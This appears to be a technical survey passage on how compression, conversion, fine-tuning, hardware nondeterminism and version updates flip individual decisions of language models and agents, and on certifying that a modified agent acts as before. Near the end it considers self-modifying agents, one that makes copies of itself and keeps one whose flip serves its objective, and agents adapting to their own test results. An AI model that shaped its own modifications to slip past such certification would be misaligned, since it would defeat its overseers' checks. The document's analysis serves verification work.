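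Router flips begin at near-ties, like flips in the final choice of token. *MoE Pretraining* (2026) compared training runs that differed mainly in how they divided the work among chips. In the first 16 training steps, the routing choices that flipped were almost exactly those with the smallest margins. By step 128, most choices differed between the runs, and a choice's margin predicted whether it would flip only slightly better than chance. By then, the early flips had led to different updates, so the runs no longer had the same weights.

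For a model with fixed weights, routing makes it harder to predict flips from the final margin. The 2ε result still holds, but ε may be large even when the rounding errors are tiny. With a logit change of 10.47, the test would require a margin of about 21 to rule out a flip. A token's large lead in the final logits can depend on a near-tie between two experts several layers earlier. Chu and colleagues tested MarginGate only on dense models, and a check of the final margin alone could miss a flip of this kind.

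## Models whose weights have been changed: compression, conversion and updates

Rounding in the arithmetic can flip a model's choices even when its weights stay fixed. Engineers also change the weights to make a model smaller, run it on a phone or teach it something new. These changes are closer to what happens when an agent modifies itself, and they usually flip more choices.

### How accuracy hides flips

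Engineers have mostly treated a compressed model as equivalent to the original if it answered about as many test questions correctly. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, also counted the individual answers that changed. They used seven sets of questions to test six ways of storing a model's numbers with fewer digits. Accuracy changed by at most 2 percentage points, but up to 13.6% of answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. On multiple-choice questions, including changes from one wrong answer to another would have raised the count by roughly 20% to 40%.

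The gains and losses cancel because wrong answers change more easily than right ones. On a question with four options, any change to a right answer makes it wrong, but a change to a wrong answer has only about a one in three chance of making it right. Dutta and colleagues found that when a model is wrong, its top two options are usually closer together, so a small change is more likely to switch their order. One 4-bit method changed 13.2% of the largest Llama 2 model's wrong answers on a general knowledge test, but only 5.0% of its right ones.

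Suppose a model with these rates gets 650 of 1,000 questions right. Compression changes about 32 of its right answers and 46 of its wrong ones. If half of the changed wrong answers become right, the model loses 32 right answers and gains 23. Its accuracy falls by only about one percentage point, although 78 answers have changed.

Dutta and colleagues argue that a compressed model should behave like the original, so the number of changed answers, or flips, matters even if accuracy holds. In a test of longer conversations, models with many flips did worse. But the number of flips doesn't determine how much they hurt performance. Felicio compressed one model in two ways that flipped nearly the same share of its token choices on mathematics problems. Accuracy fell by 33 percentage points with one method and rose by 5 with the other.

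### Flips as random noise

The simplest model of these flips treats compression as random noise. Take a choice between two options where the leader is ahead by m. Compression changes both scores, so the new margin is m + e, where e is the change in the leader's score minus the change in the runner-up's. The choice flips if e is below −m. The 2ε test asks how far below zero e could possibly go. The noise model instead assumes that e follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Dividing by σ gives

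P(flip) = P(e < −m) = P(e/σ < −m/σ) = Φ(−m/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x.

| Margin divided by σ | Chance of a flip |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 31% |
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.13% |
| 4 | 0.003% |

Suppose σ is 0.5 and an agent faces 1,000 choices, of which 100 have a margin of 0.25, 300 have a margin of 1 and 600 have a margin of 2. We should expect about 31 flips in the first group, 7 in the second and almost none in the third. The 100 choices with the smallest margin would produce about four fifths of the flips.

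If the margins near zero are spread evenly, with a share ρ of choices per unit of margin, the average flip rate is ρσ/√(2π), or about 0.4ρσ. Halving the noise halves the flip rate, as it does under a margin condition where ζ = 1. A worst-case calculation that allows for errors of up to 2σ counts every choice with a margin below 2σ and gives 2ρσ, five times as much.

Felicio tested a version of this that doesn't need the normal distribution. If the margin is as likely to rise as to fall, the flip rate is about ρ times half the average size of the change. The study covered 802 compressed or perturbed copies of 19 language models. At close choices, compression lowered the margin about as often as it raised it, and the measured flip rate on each of five collections of text was between 0.93 and 1.09 times the predicted rate.

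The flip rate was also close to the average total variation distance between the original and the copy, with a median ratio of 1.05. This isn't guaranteed, because the proven bound allows several times more flips. But it makes total variation more useful than the usual KL divergence for comparing compression reports. When Felicio compared copies across different models and texts, the copy with the lower KL divergence had more flips in 11% of cases, compared with about 1% for the copy with the lower total variation.

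The σ in the formula is the noise in the margin, which can be much smaller than the noise in the scores. Xiao and Cao (2026), in *When Does Low-Bit Quantization Preserve the Decisions of Vector Search?*, studied programs that search for the stored items closest to a query. Compressing the query shifts its distance to every item in a similar way, and the shared part of the shift cancels when the program compares two items. As a result, the comparison errors in one collection had about a seventh of the variance that independent errors would have produced.

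More accurate scores can lead to more flips. Rotating the data before compression raised the rank correlation between estimated and true distances from 0.75 to 0.91, but it also raised the share of wrong comparisons from 5.8% to 8.8%. After the rotation, the errors in the two distances being compared had less in common, so less of the error cancelled.

### Reward models and judges

A *reward model* scores a language model's answers, and developers use the scores to choose between answers or to train other models. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (*The Vulnerability Window*, 2026) tested the normal-noise formula on eight reward models compressed to 4 bits by several methods. They estimated σ from half of 2,985 answer pairs, then predicted the flip rate on the other half.

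The formula correctly predicted where the flips would occur, as between 89% and 100% of them had margins below 2σ. But it overestimated their number in all 30 combinations of model and method. With one common method, it predicted a flip rate of 11.8% for the smallest model, where the true rate was 7.5%, and 2.1% for the largest, where the true rate was 1.2%. Shewale and colleagues do not explain the overestimate.

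Larger models had fewer flips because their margins were wider relative to the noise. In one family, the share of margins below 2σ fell from 25% at 0.6 billion parameters to 7% at 8 billion. Accuracy was a poor guide to how many decisions flipped. One model changed 119 of its 2,985 decisions, 60 for the worse and 59 for the better, so its accuracy fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

The formula failed for some *generative judges*, which are ordinary language models that read two answers and name the better one. Their margin is the logit difference between "A" and "B". For one judge, the formula predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, but 37.6% did. Some of these flips had margins of 3σ to 5σ, where normally distributed noise would cause almost none. This judge was weak, choosing correctly only 67% of the time, and 90% of its margins were below 2σ. Even so, a safety check that treated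 every margin above 3σ as secure would have missed many of its flips.

As in the earlier bound based on average score changes, a flip needs either a small margin or a large error. The original model is enough to measure how common small margins are, but finding out how often large errors occur requires measuring the compressed model. Assuming that errors are normally distributed implies that large ones are extremely rare, which was wrong for this judge.

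Measuring the flip rate can be more accurate than calculating it with a formula. When Shewale and colleagues used 200 problems to predict flips on similar ones, the measured rate was off by an average of 1.0 percentage point and the formula by 2.4. But a measured rate applies only to the kind of situation that produced it. When they moved from one set of problems to a very different one, the measured rate from the first set was off by 3.4 points. The formula, applied to the margins in the new set, was off by 0.6 points in one direction and 1.1 in the other.

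### Flips at high confidence

Comparing an original model with a compressed one usually involves changing other things too, such as the serving program. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) measured the effects of compression and of these other changes separately, using two models that choose from a fixed list of options, for example to decide what a customer wants. Restarting the server, changing the batch size and switching serving programs each flipped between 0 and 0.92% of 2,400 decisions. Compression to 8 bits flipped between 0.9% and 2.1%, and compression to 4 bits flipped between 3.5% and 5.8%. The mildest 8-bit method flipped 21 of the smaller model's decisions, only one more than the number that flipped when the server running that model's noisiest 4-bit version was restarted.

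Most flips occurred where the original model was unsure. The smaller model gave its top option a probability below 0.7 on 16% of 31,275 questions, and these questions accounted for at least 86% of its flips under every method. Even where the original models were at least 90% confident, the 4-bit method with the most flips changed 11 of the smaller model's 18,125 decisions and 28 of the larger model's 19,233.

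The most confident decision that flipped in the smaller model had a probability of 0.969. With softmax at T = 1, the leading option's logit must have been at least 3.4 above any other, so compression changed that margin by more than 3.4. At the larger model's rate, compression would change about 1,500 of an agent's decisions in every million confident ones. That may be acceptable for sorting customer messages, but not for decisions where a single error is catastrophic.

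Accuracy again showed little of this. Another 4-bit version of the larger model changed 1,000 answers on the full set. Of these, 436 went from right to wrong, 430 went from wrong to right, and 134 went from one wrong answer to another, for a net loss of six correct answers.

### Sound and broken conversions

Before a model can run on a phone or a particular server, engineers often have to convert it to another program's format, usually rounding its numbers to 8 bits. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) converted four image classifiers and a text classifier with four widely used tools. The 34 conversions that kept full precision changed no decisions. But one 8-bit conversion of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changed 4.07% of 7,854 decisions while its accuracy fell by only 0.15 points.

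Rane measured how well margins predict flips using *AUROC*, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen flipped input had a smaller original margin than a randomly chosen unflipped one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. Before the main tests, Rane publicly predicted that AUROC would be at least 0.85 for every 8-bit conversion of the image classifiers.

| Image classifier | Decisions changed | Change in accuracy (points) | AUROC of the original margin |
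|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.4–8.1% | −0.15 to −1.9 | 0.90–0.97 |
| DeiT tiny | 3.7–9.7% | −0.06 to −0.8 | 0.92–0.96 |
| MobileNetV3 | 10–73% | −2.6 to −55 | 0.68–0.92 |
| EfficientNet | 17–98% | −9 to −84 | 0.63–0.84 |

The results refuted the claim. Margins predicted flips well for the first two classifiers, whose accuracy roughly held, but poorly for several conversions that plainly broke the other two. In the noise model, σ was so large for those conversions that even wide margins behaved like near-ties. An agent's old margins therefore help to predict its flips only if the modification left most of its behaviour intact, which someone has to check separately.

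Rane also found a way to check conversions using only 200 images. Before any conversion, Rane picked the 200 images with the smallest margins from a pool of 2,000, then flagged a conversion if it changed any of those 200 decisions. This flagged none of the exact conversions and all 40 image conversions that changed at least 0.5% of decisions on the full test. Using 200 random images instead caught 95% of those 40.

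The effect of an 8-bit conversion depends partly on chance, because the tools use sample inputs to decide how to round. Two conversions of ResNet-50 made with the same tool but different samples gave different answers on 3.44% of images, almost as many as the 4.07% on which one of them differed from the original. Rounding is deterministic once the sample is fixed, but this result makes it reasonable to treat the error as a random draw.

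### Shifts that noise alone doesn't explain

The noise model assumes that compression leaves margins the same on average. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) found that this did not hold for a small model that reads a question with named options and gives each option a probability. Rounding shifted the margins by a fixed amount and added noise, rather than shrinking them all by the same proportion, as had been proposed. Shewale and colleagues did find shrinkage with one method, most strongly in their smallest reward model.

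If the new margin is c·m − b plus noise, the chance of a flip becomes Φ(−(c·m − b)/σ). Shrinkage alone can't flip a choice, because the margin stays positive, but it makes it easier for noise to do so. With σ = 1, a margin of 3 flips 0.13% of the time. Subtracting 0.4 from every margin raises this to 0.5%, while multiplying every margin by 0.6 raises it to 3.6%. Shrinkage therefore does the most damage at wide margins, which a user would expect to be safe.

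Khan and Tiwari predicted the flip rate on new questions to within 1.1 percentage points by fitting a straight line to the margins before and after rounding. When they deleted layers or other parts of the network, the same method was off by as much as 9 points. Unfamiliar questions produced many more flips.

| Change to the model | Flips on familiar kinds of question | Flips on unfamiliar kinds |
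|---|---|---|
| 16-bit format (BF16) | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| 6-bit rounding | 1.3% | 5.9% |
| 4-bit rounding | 4.3% | 21.4% |
| Six layers deleted | 0.9% | 9.1% |

Small margins were common on the unfamiliar questions, where the model did little better than guessing. A flip rate measured on an agent's usual work may therefore be several times too low for new situations.

### Fine-tuning and version updates

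Training changes a model on purpose, so there is less reason to expect its chosen actions to flip only when the top scores are nearly tied. The evidence so far is mixed. Felicio did not test fine-tuning and warns that its effects "must be checked, not assumed".

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compares successive releases of open models, such as Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, to find questions that the old version answered correctly and the new one got wrong. For example, one old model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor named the howler monkey. The table shows how well low confidence in the old model predicted these new errors across five updates. On multiple-choice questions, the old model's margin predicted them about as well as its confidence did.

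| Task | AUROC of low confidence in the old model |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice (MMLU-Pro) | 0.74–0.84 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.54–0.68 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 0.55–0.70 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 0.44–0.64 |

Margins therefore predict flips after an update when the answer is a single choice, though less well than for Rane's sound conversions. They predict little when the answer is a long piece of reasoning or a program. Sheng and Lu suggest this is because a long answer depends on many choices, and a model can write a wrong answer with high confidence.

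In a sixth update, from Llama 2 to the much stronger Llama 3, the AUROC on multiple-choice questions was 0.30. Among the questions that the old model answered correctly, it had tended to be *more* confident on those that the new model got wrong. The old model answered few questions correctly, so the estimate is imprecise, but small margins no longer seem to predict flips after an update this large.

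Some answers that go from right to wrong after training were only lucky guesses before it. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) corrects for this. If a model scores 70% on four-option questions both before and after training, the correction estimates that lucky guesses account for right answers on 10% of all questions, and that 3% of questions went from right to wrong by chance. It assumes that the guesses before and after training are independent. A lightly modified model will probably repeat many of its guesses, so the correction may be too large for small updates.

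Adding new options can also narrow the margins. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) studies image classifiers that learn additional categories with each update. The new categories reduce the margins of the old ones, which makes previously correct answers easier to overturn. The paper proposes a training method that preserves the old margins.

Studies of individual tokens seem more encouraging. *What Broke & Why* (2026) compared a language model before and after reinforcement learning on mathematical text. Log-probabilities changed more for tokens that the original model predicted with less certainty, with a rank correlation of 0.95. The half of the tokens predicted with less certainty accounted for 99.8% of the total change.

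Part of this pattern follows from how softmax works. Lowering a token's logit by 1 lowers its log-probability by 0.62 if the token has a probability of 50%, but by only 0.002 if it has a probability of 99.9%. Even if training changed the logits of confident and uncertain tokens equally, the effect would appear concentrated on the uncertain ones, so the result doesn't prove that training left the margins of confident choices unchanged.

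*Sparse but Critical* (2026) offers more direct evidence. It looked only at positions where reinforcement learning had changed the token probabilities a lot. The model's top token changed at about 70% of these positions, but in more than 80% of cases the new top token had already been among the original model's top three. The training therefore mostly promoted tokens that the model already ranked highly. These flips weren't necessarily near-ties, though, because the third-ranked token can be much less probable than the first.

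Answers can also keep changing after accuracy has levelled off, as Atari agents' actions do. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) tracked problems that a model had solved in every attempt at some point during training. In 21% of later reviews, some attempts failed. Some of these failures were due to chance and not to a loss of ability. A model that solves a problem 95% of the time has a 44% chance of getting 16 attempts in a row right, and will probably fail at least once in the next 16.

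### What compression shows about modified agents

The noise model works for compression because nobody chooses the rounding errors for their effect on behaviour, but the effects don't always average out. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) compared real rounding errors with random errors of the same size. In one Llama model, the random errors changed a measure of safety behaviour by about 1 percentage point on average, which could be chance. The real errors changed it by about 9 points more, in the same direction. Reversing the sign of every error seemed to push the behaviour the other way. The same pattern appeared in a second model, with the directions swapped.

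Shewale and colleagues also found that one 4-bit method made one family of reward models easier to fool with persuasive wrong answers and another family harder to fool. Compression can therefore push a particular model in a consistent direction, but the direction seems to depend on the model.

Training changes scores in an intended direction, so it can reverse even choices with large margins. Suppose developers train an assistant to refuse a kind of request that it used to answer. The old margin in favour of answering may be ten times the σ of any compression method, and successful training will still reverse it. The 2ε result holds here too, because the scores for those requests have changed a great deal. But an average over ordinary requests may barely show the change, and Rane's 200 near-ties may not include any such requests.

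The compression results are therefore good evidence about an agent that rounds its weights or moves itself to new hardware. If most of its behaviour is intact, its choices should flip mainly at near-ties, and a test set of near-ties should reveal the flips. The results are much weaker evidence about an agent that retrains itself. Testers of such an agent would also have to check the confident choices that matter most, because the training may have been meant to change them.

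Selecting among compressed copies can favor certain errors, even if the errors are random. Under the noise model, a choice with a margin of 2σ flips in only 2.3% of compressed copies. But if an agent makes 100 such copies of itself with independent errors, there is a 90% chance that at least one has the flip. If the agent then keeps the copy that does best on some objective, and the flip helps with that objective, that copy is likely to have the flip.

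## From one changed action to a changed outcome

A language model can make 2,000 token choices while solving a single problem, so a flip rate of one in every 2,000 choices would average one flip over that problem. A long task can take many times as many choices. Whether two versions of an agent behave alike over a whole task depends on how flips build up and on what happens after the first one.

### Flips over many steps

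Suppose two versions of an agent start the same task. As long as they have agreed so far, they choose differently at the next step with probability p. If the steps are independent, they agree on L steps in a row with probability (1 − p)^L, so

P(at least one flip in L steps) = 1 − (1 − p)^L.

With p = 0.0005 and L = 2,000, this is about 63%.

| Steps L | p = 0.0005 | p = 0.000005 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9% | 0.05% |
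| 2,000 | 63% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 99.3% | 4.9% |

When the chance is small, it is close to pL, so a task ten times as long needs a flip rate ten times lower to be equally safe. Under a margin condition with ζ = 1, reaching that lower rate requires score changes to be ten times smaller.

Real steps aren't independent, because some tasks contain far more near-ties than others. If half of all tasks have p = 0.001 and the other half never flip, the average is still 0.0005, but only 43% of 2,000-step tasks contain a flip. Whether or not steps are independent, the chance of at least one flip can't exceed the average p times L, which is 100% in this example.

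### The same sum for random policies

A similar limit applies to agents that choose at random. Let v be the largest total variation distance between the two versions' choice probabilities in any situation. If the versions share their randomness in a suitable way, they choose differently with probability at most v each time they face the same situation. The total variation distance between their whole sequences of actions is therefore at most 1 − (1 − v)^L, which is never more than Lv. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove the simpler, linear bound for language models in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, where the distributions of the text written before step t differ by at most (t − 1)v.

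For a softmax policy, v is at most ε/(2T). At T = 1 and ε = 0.001, this bound is 0.0005, so the limit over 2,000 steps is again 63%.

Li and colleagues also use a second route, which gives a much lower limit here. The KL divergence between whole sequences is the sum of the average divergences at each step, and total variation distance never exceeds the square root of half the KL divergence. Combining this with the earlier softmax limit of ε²/(2T²) per step gives

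total variation distance over L steps ≤ ε√L/(2T).

With the same figures, the limit is 2.2%, so the probability of any outcome, such as solving the task, can change by at most 2.2 percentage points. Similarly, 2,000 tosses would hardly help anyone tell a coin that lands heads 50.05% of the time from a fair one. Individual runs of the two versions can still differ often, but the mix of outcomes stays almost the same.

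Argmax has no such limit, because when its choice flips, an action's probability goes from 0 to 1 and the KL divergence is infinite. The softmax limit also stops being useful at T = 0.01, where it rises to 2.2.

If the future is discounted, the sum stays finite however long the task lasts. *Dual Policy Iteration* (2018) proves a version that requires only the average difference between two policies' choice probabilities. If that average is α over the situations the first policy visits, and the discount factor is γ, the discounted distributions of situations the two policies visit differ by at most α/(1 − γ) in total variation. For α = 0.0005 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.05.

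Bounds of this kind can be too weak to use on long texts. In reinforcement learning for language models, engineers often estimate the benefit of an update using text from a slightly different version of the model. The traditional bound on the error in that estimate grows with the square of the text's length. Li and colleagues calculate that for 4,096 tokens, a KL divergence of 0.0001 per token and a maximum reward of 1, this bound is 1,677. Their best bound from the same KL figures is 8.2, still several times the maximum reward.

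### Why the first flip matters most

Until the first flip, both versions have seen and done the same things, so comparing their scores shows whether they will act alike. After the flip, they face different situations. If the old route planner turns left at a junction and the new one turns right, the score-change bound still limits how much their scores can differ at any one junction, but the planners are now at different junctions. They would usually make different choices from then on, even if they scored every later junction identically.

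After one changed action, a planner may return to its original route. A language model may still reach the same answer after one changed token, but it can't fully return to its original path because that token remains in the text it reads.

The earlier limit on lost reward, 2ε/(1 − γ), covers everything that happens after a flip, but only if the scores are accurate estimates of long-run value. A language model's logits don't estimate long-run value, so two tokens with equal logits can lead to answers of very different quality.

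Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, describe two runs of a bug-fixing agent on the same software task at temperature zero. Both runs produced the same 93 tokens of reasoning. The first run then planned to search for a particular class in the code and went on to search a single file, while the second planned to check the source code and searched a whole directory. The first run inserted its fix in the wrong place and failed the task, and the second found the right place and succeeded.

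An early flip can do more damage because more steps follow it. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound on the error in estimating an update's benefit. In this bound, a change at one token is weighted in proportion to the number of tokens still to come. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a change at the first token therefore has ten times the weight of the same change at token 900. The paper's training method limits changes more tightly at early tokens for this reason, and it had the best average score in the paper's tests on competition mathematics. The weights come from a worst case, though, so a particular early flip may do no harm.

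### BF16 against FP16

*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, September 2026) measured when a language model's outputs first diverge between two 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16. Each model ran on the same chip in both formats and always took the top-scoring token. Repeated runs in one format gave identical text, but switching formats changed the text for 49% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and task. The 100% came from versions of Qwen2.5 that seem to have a separate problem with these formats, and one of them diverged at the first token on every prompt. Four of the other models diverged on between 59% and 82% of prompts.

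The smallest model, TinyLlama, diverged on 59 of 100 school mathematics problems. In 30 of those, the top two tokens were exactly tied at the first flip. Where the texts agreed, the median margin between the top two tokens at comparable steps was 5.9. The rounding differences inside the network were no larger for the prompts that diverged, so the margin determined which prompts flipped.

Du and colleagues then tried to repair the flips by recomputing part of the model in the more precise FP32 format. The next table shows how often TinyLlama's two versions gave identical text.

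| What was recomputed in FP32 | Identical text |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% |
| Final layer, when the margin was below 0.001 | 63% |
| Final layer, at every step | 60% |
| Final layer and part of the network before it | 44–52% |
| All arithmetic | 88% |

The selective method recomputed about 1% of steps and added less than 4% to the running time. Recomputing the final layer at every step took about 2.5 times as long and worked slightly less well. Du and colleagues attribute the weaker result to new flips at steps where the two versions would otherwise have agreed. Even with all arithmetic in FP32, 12% of the texts differed, because the stored weights still carried the rounding of their original formats.

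They also tried rounding the logits to the nearest 0.001, with a fixed rule for breaking ties. This had no effect, because a logit typically differed by about 0.026 between the formats, too much for the rounding to make the two versions' scores match.

Selective recomputation can't help when the error comes from earlier in the network, because the two versions then feed different numbers into the final layer. It gave no benefit with batches of eight or more prompts. When Du and colleagues stored the whole network in an 8-bit format, selective recomputation raised agreement by only 1 percentage point. MarginGate, which recomputes the entire step, is slower but can correct these errors.

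### Margins and shifts on different GPUs

Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran three models on three types of Nvidia GPU. In ordinary BF16, the models produced different text on at least two of the GPUs for between 31% and 100% of problems, with a median of about 85% across models and tasks. The first difference came after 65 to 208 tokens on average.

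They recorded the margin at 2.6 million token choices and measured how much it shifted from one GPU to another. They measured the shift only up to the first flip, because later positions in the two texts aren't comparable.

Most margins were wide, with medians between 4 and 19 for the three models. But about 1% were below 0.1, and about one in 10,000 was below 0.001. The share of margins below a small value x was roughly proportional to x, so these models satisfy a margin condition with ζ = 1. Making the shifts ten times smaller therefore makes flips only ten times rarer, and as Cooper and colleagues point out, only exact agreement removes them entirely.

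A shift can change the choice only if it is larger than the margin and in the right direction. Cooper and colleagues therefore estimate the flip rate per token as

p = ½ × P(margin < size of shift),

treating margins and shifts as independent. If a tenth of a percent of margins lie in each interval of 0.01 near zero, a typical BF16 shift of 0.063 gives a p of about 0.3%. Over 300 tokens, the chance of at least one flip is then about 61%.

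Using the full distributions of margins and shifts, they predicted the share of problems that would diverge with the formula 1 − (1 − p)^L. The measured shares ranged from 0.08% to 100%, and the predictions were typically too high by a factor of about 1.5, which is close for such a simple model. Near-ties that cluster in a few difficult problems could explain some of the overestimate.

Margins at the first flip shrank along with the shifts. The table compares ordinary BF16 with LayerCast, Yuan and colleagues' method for doing the arithmetic in FP32.

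| | Ordinary BF16 | LayerCast |
|---|---|---|
| Median shift in the margin | 0.063 | 0.00002–0.00004 |
| Median margin at the first flip | 0.125 | 0.00001–0.00007 |
| Problems with different text | 31–100% | 0–0.5% |

Cooper and colleagues went further by fixing the order of addition in most of the network, so that those parts gave identical results on every GPU. Only one problem in one of the twelve tests still diverged. At the token where it diverged, one GPU had an exact tie and the other two had a margin of 0.0000038. A part of the network they hadn't fixed caused the difference, but the final answer was the same on all three GPUs.

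### Changed wording and changed results

A different text can still contain the same answer. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between producing identical output, keeping the same distribution of outputs, and keeping the same meaning or task result. An auditor who has to reproduce a logged response needs identical output, but most users care more about the meaning or task result.

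In Du and colleagues' test of TinyLlama, 41% of the pairs of texts were identical across formats, and 58% reached the same final answer. About 29% of the pairs that diverged therefore still agreed on the answer. The model solved only about 2% of problems of this kind in a related test, so most of the disagreements were probably between two wrong answers.

In programming, by contrast, Qwen2.5-3B wrote identical code for only 26.2% of 164 problems, but its two versions got the same verdict from automatic tests on all but 4 problems (97.6% agreement). Two different wrong programs count as agreement here, but the model solved about half of the problems, so such pairs can't explain most of the agreement.

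The same model was much less consistent on school mathematics. Of 100 problems, it solved 9 only in BF16 and 10 only in FP16, so 19 results changed while accuracy went from 27% to 28%. Only 2% of results changed for Llama-3.2-3B, which solved 66% of the problems. How often a flip matters depends on the task and the model. Stronger models may be more robust, but two models aren't enough to show that.

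Divergence can also change the length of a model's answer, which affects the price for anyone who pays by the token, even if the answer is correct. Yuan and colleagues tested 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. In BF16, the length of a reasoning model's answer to a competition problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens across these combinations, compared with about 210 tokens for an ordinary model from a related family. In FP32, both standard deviations were zero.

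### Repeated requests to deployed services

For years, users of online services have seen outputs vary at temperature zero. *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) found that setting the temperature to zero made ChatGPT's programs more consistent but not identical. The programs passed a similar share of tests at all three temperatures studied.

In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) sent the same questions ten times to each of five hosted models, at temperature zero with a fixed random seed. On some tasks, accuracy differed by 5 to 15 percentage points between the best and worst runs. The table shows how often all ten runs agreed for two of the models.

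| Task | GPT-4o, same text | GPT-4o, same answer | Mixtral, same text | Mixtral, same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering three objects | 36.8% | 99.6% | 16.4% | 74.8% |
| European history | 9.1% | 81.2% | 23.6% | 55.2% |
| College mathematics | 0% | 50.0% | 0% | 7.0% |

Accuracy again did not reflect many of the changes. On college mathematics, Mixtral answered 75% of the questions correctly in at least one of ten runs but only 3% correctly in all ten, so 72% were right in some runs and wrong in others. Longer answers tended to vary more, as the formula for repeated steps would predict, though harder questions may also lead to longer answers.

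These models are now old, and some newer services don't allow the same test. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 doesn't let users set the temperature. GPT-5 wrote test cases for software requirements in three runs, each with a success rate close to 96%. For 33 of the 43 requirements, the number of valid test cases was the same in all three runs, although the cases themselves could differ.

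Studies of this kind measure how much a service's outputs vary but can't isolate the cause. The user usually can't see which chip handled a request, how many other requests shared its batch, or which number format the service used. Joshi and colleagues add that a provider may replace the model without changing its name. Without the full logits, a user can't tell whether a flip began at a near-tie or with a large change in the scores. Atil and colleagues got identical outputs when they ran one of the models, Llama-3-8B, on their own chips without the usual speed optimisations. This suggests that the way services run models contributes to the variation, but it doesn't show which part of that process is responsible.

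Even researchers who control the hardware can mistake the cause of a divergence. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard prompt format for Llama-3.2 includes the current date, so runs on different days received slightly different prompts. This difference, not the GPU, caused up to 37.6% of problems to diverge. They held the date constant for their reported results.

### Agents that use tools

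An agent that uses tools acts on the results of its earlier actions, so one flip can change both its own text and the information it receives. Bjarnason and colleagues ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 tasks, in twelve combinations of model, supporting software and temperature. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points in the share of tasks solved, depending on the combination. Setting the temperature to zero didn't reduce this spread. For one model, it delayed the first difference between runs from a median of token 5 to token 56, still within the first 1% of the run.

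Many more individual results changed than you would guess from the overall success rates. At temperature zero, a model accessed through its developer's online service solved 35.4% of tasks on an average attempt. It solved 60.3% at least once in five attempts, so at least about a quarter of the tasks had both successful and failed attempts. *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a smaller example. Two runs of one agent at temperature zero solved 88 and 91 of the same 100 tasks, but 6 tasks went from success to failure and 9 from failure to success.

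Comparing a modified agent with the original therefore requires repeated runs of both. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the typical spread they measured, detecting a real difference of 2 percentage points takes about 9 runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36.

Agents can be more consistent in which tools they choose than in how they use them. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) ran six models ten times on 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting. The tools were simulated and always gave the same response to the same input. The average similarity between runs was 0.87 for the sequences of tools and 0.69 for the inputs to those tools, where 1 means identical. The final messages matched exactly less than 5% of the time.

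When a model used similar sequences of tools across its runs, it completed the task correctly 90% of the time, compared with 61% when the sequences varied more. Variation in the inputs to the tools didn't predict failure. Yagubyan ran the models at temperature 1, so most of the variation probably came from random sampling rather than small changes in the scores. Difficult or vague tasks could also cause both inconsistency and failure. Many of the differences in inputs were harmless, such as writing "alice" instead of "Alice", but a change to the amount of a payment wouldn't be.

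## Certifying that a modified agent will act as before

Suppose a company has spent months testing an agent that handles customers' payments. The agent then changes, perhaps because engineers retrained it or it rewrote part of its own memory. Repeating every test is expensive, so the company compares the two versions' scores on a sample of old requests. No score moved by more than 0.05, so the company concludes that the agent will act as before. That conclusion depends on several other facts, most of which the company hasn't checked.

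### From small score changes to the same actions

The limit of 0.05 has to hold in deployment, not just on the sample. A random sample of real traffic can show that larger changes are rare, but not that they never happen. If larger changes occurred on 2% of requests, the chance of seeing none in 149 requests would be 0.98¹⁴⁹, or just under 5%. So 149 requests without a larger change give 95% confidence that the rate is below 2%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million such requests.

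This calculation fails if the company keeps checking and stops as soon as the results look good enough. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, simulated updates that changed exactly 2% of decisions. When they recalculated an ordinary 95% confidence limit after every five requests, 33% of these updates were eventually certified as changing less than 2%. A test designed for continuous checking avoids this problem and needs slightly more data, 172 clean results instead of 149.

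The sample must also be new to the agent. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, requires developers to freeze the modified agent before they draw the test sample, since an agent that has seen earlier results may have adapted to them. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, prove a related limit for agents that choose their own modifications using finite data. Good results on that data carry over to new data, whatever its distribution, only if the complexity of all the models the agent could reach is capped. For example, an agent that fits a curve to data might add a term whenever this improves the fit, and without a cap it ends up fitting noise. None of these guarantees covers a change in the traffic.

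The company also needs to know the margins in future situations, but its logs contain only past requests. Khan and Tiwari found several times as many flips on unfamiliar kinds of question. After the first flip in a task, the new version may also reach situations that the old one never reached.

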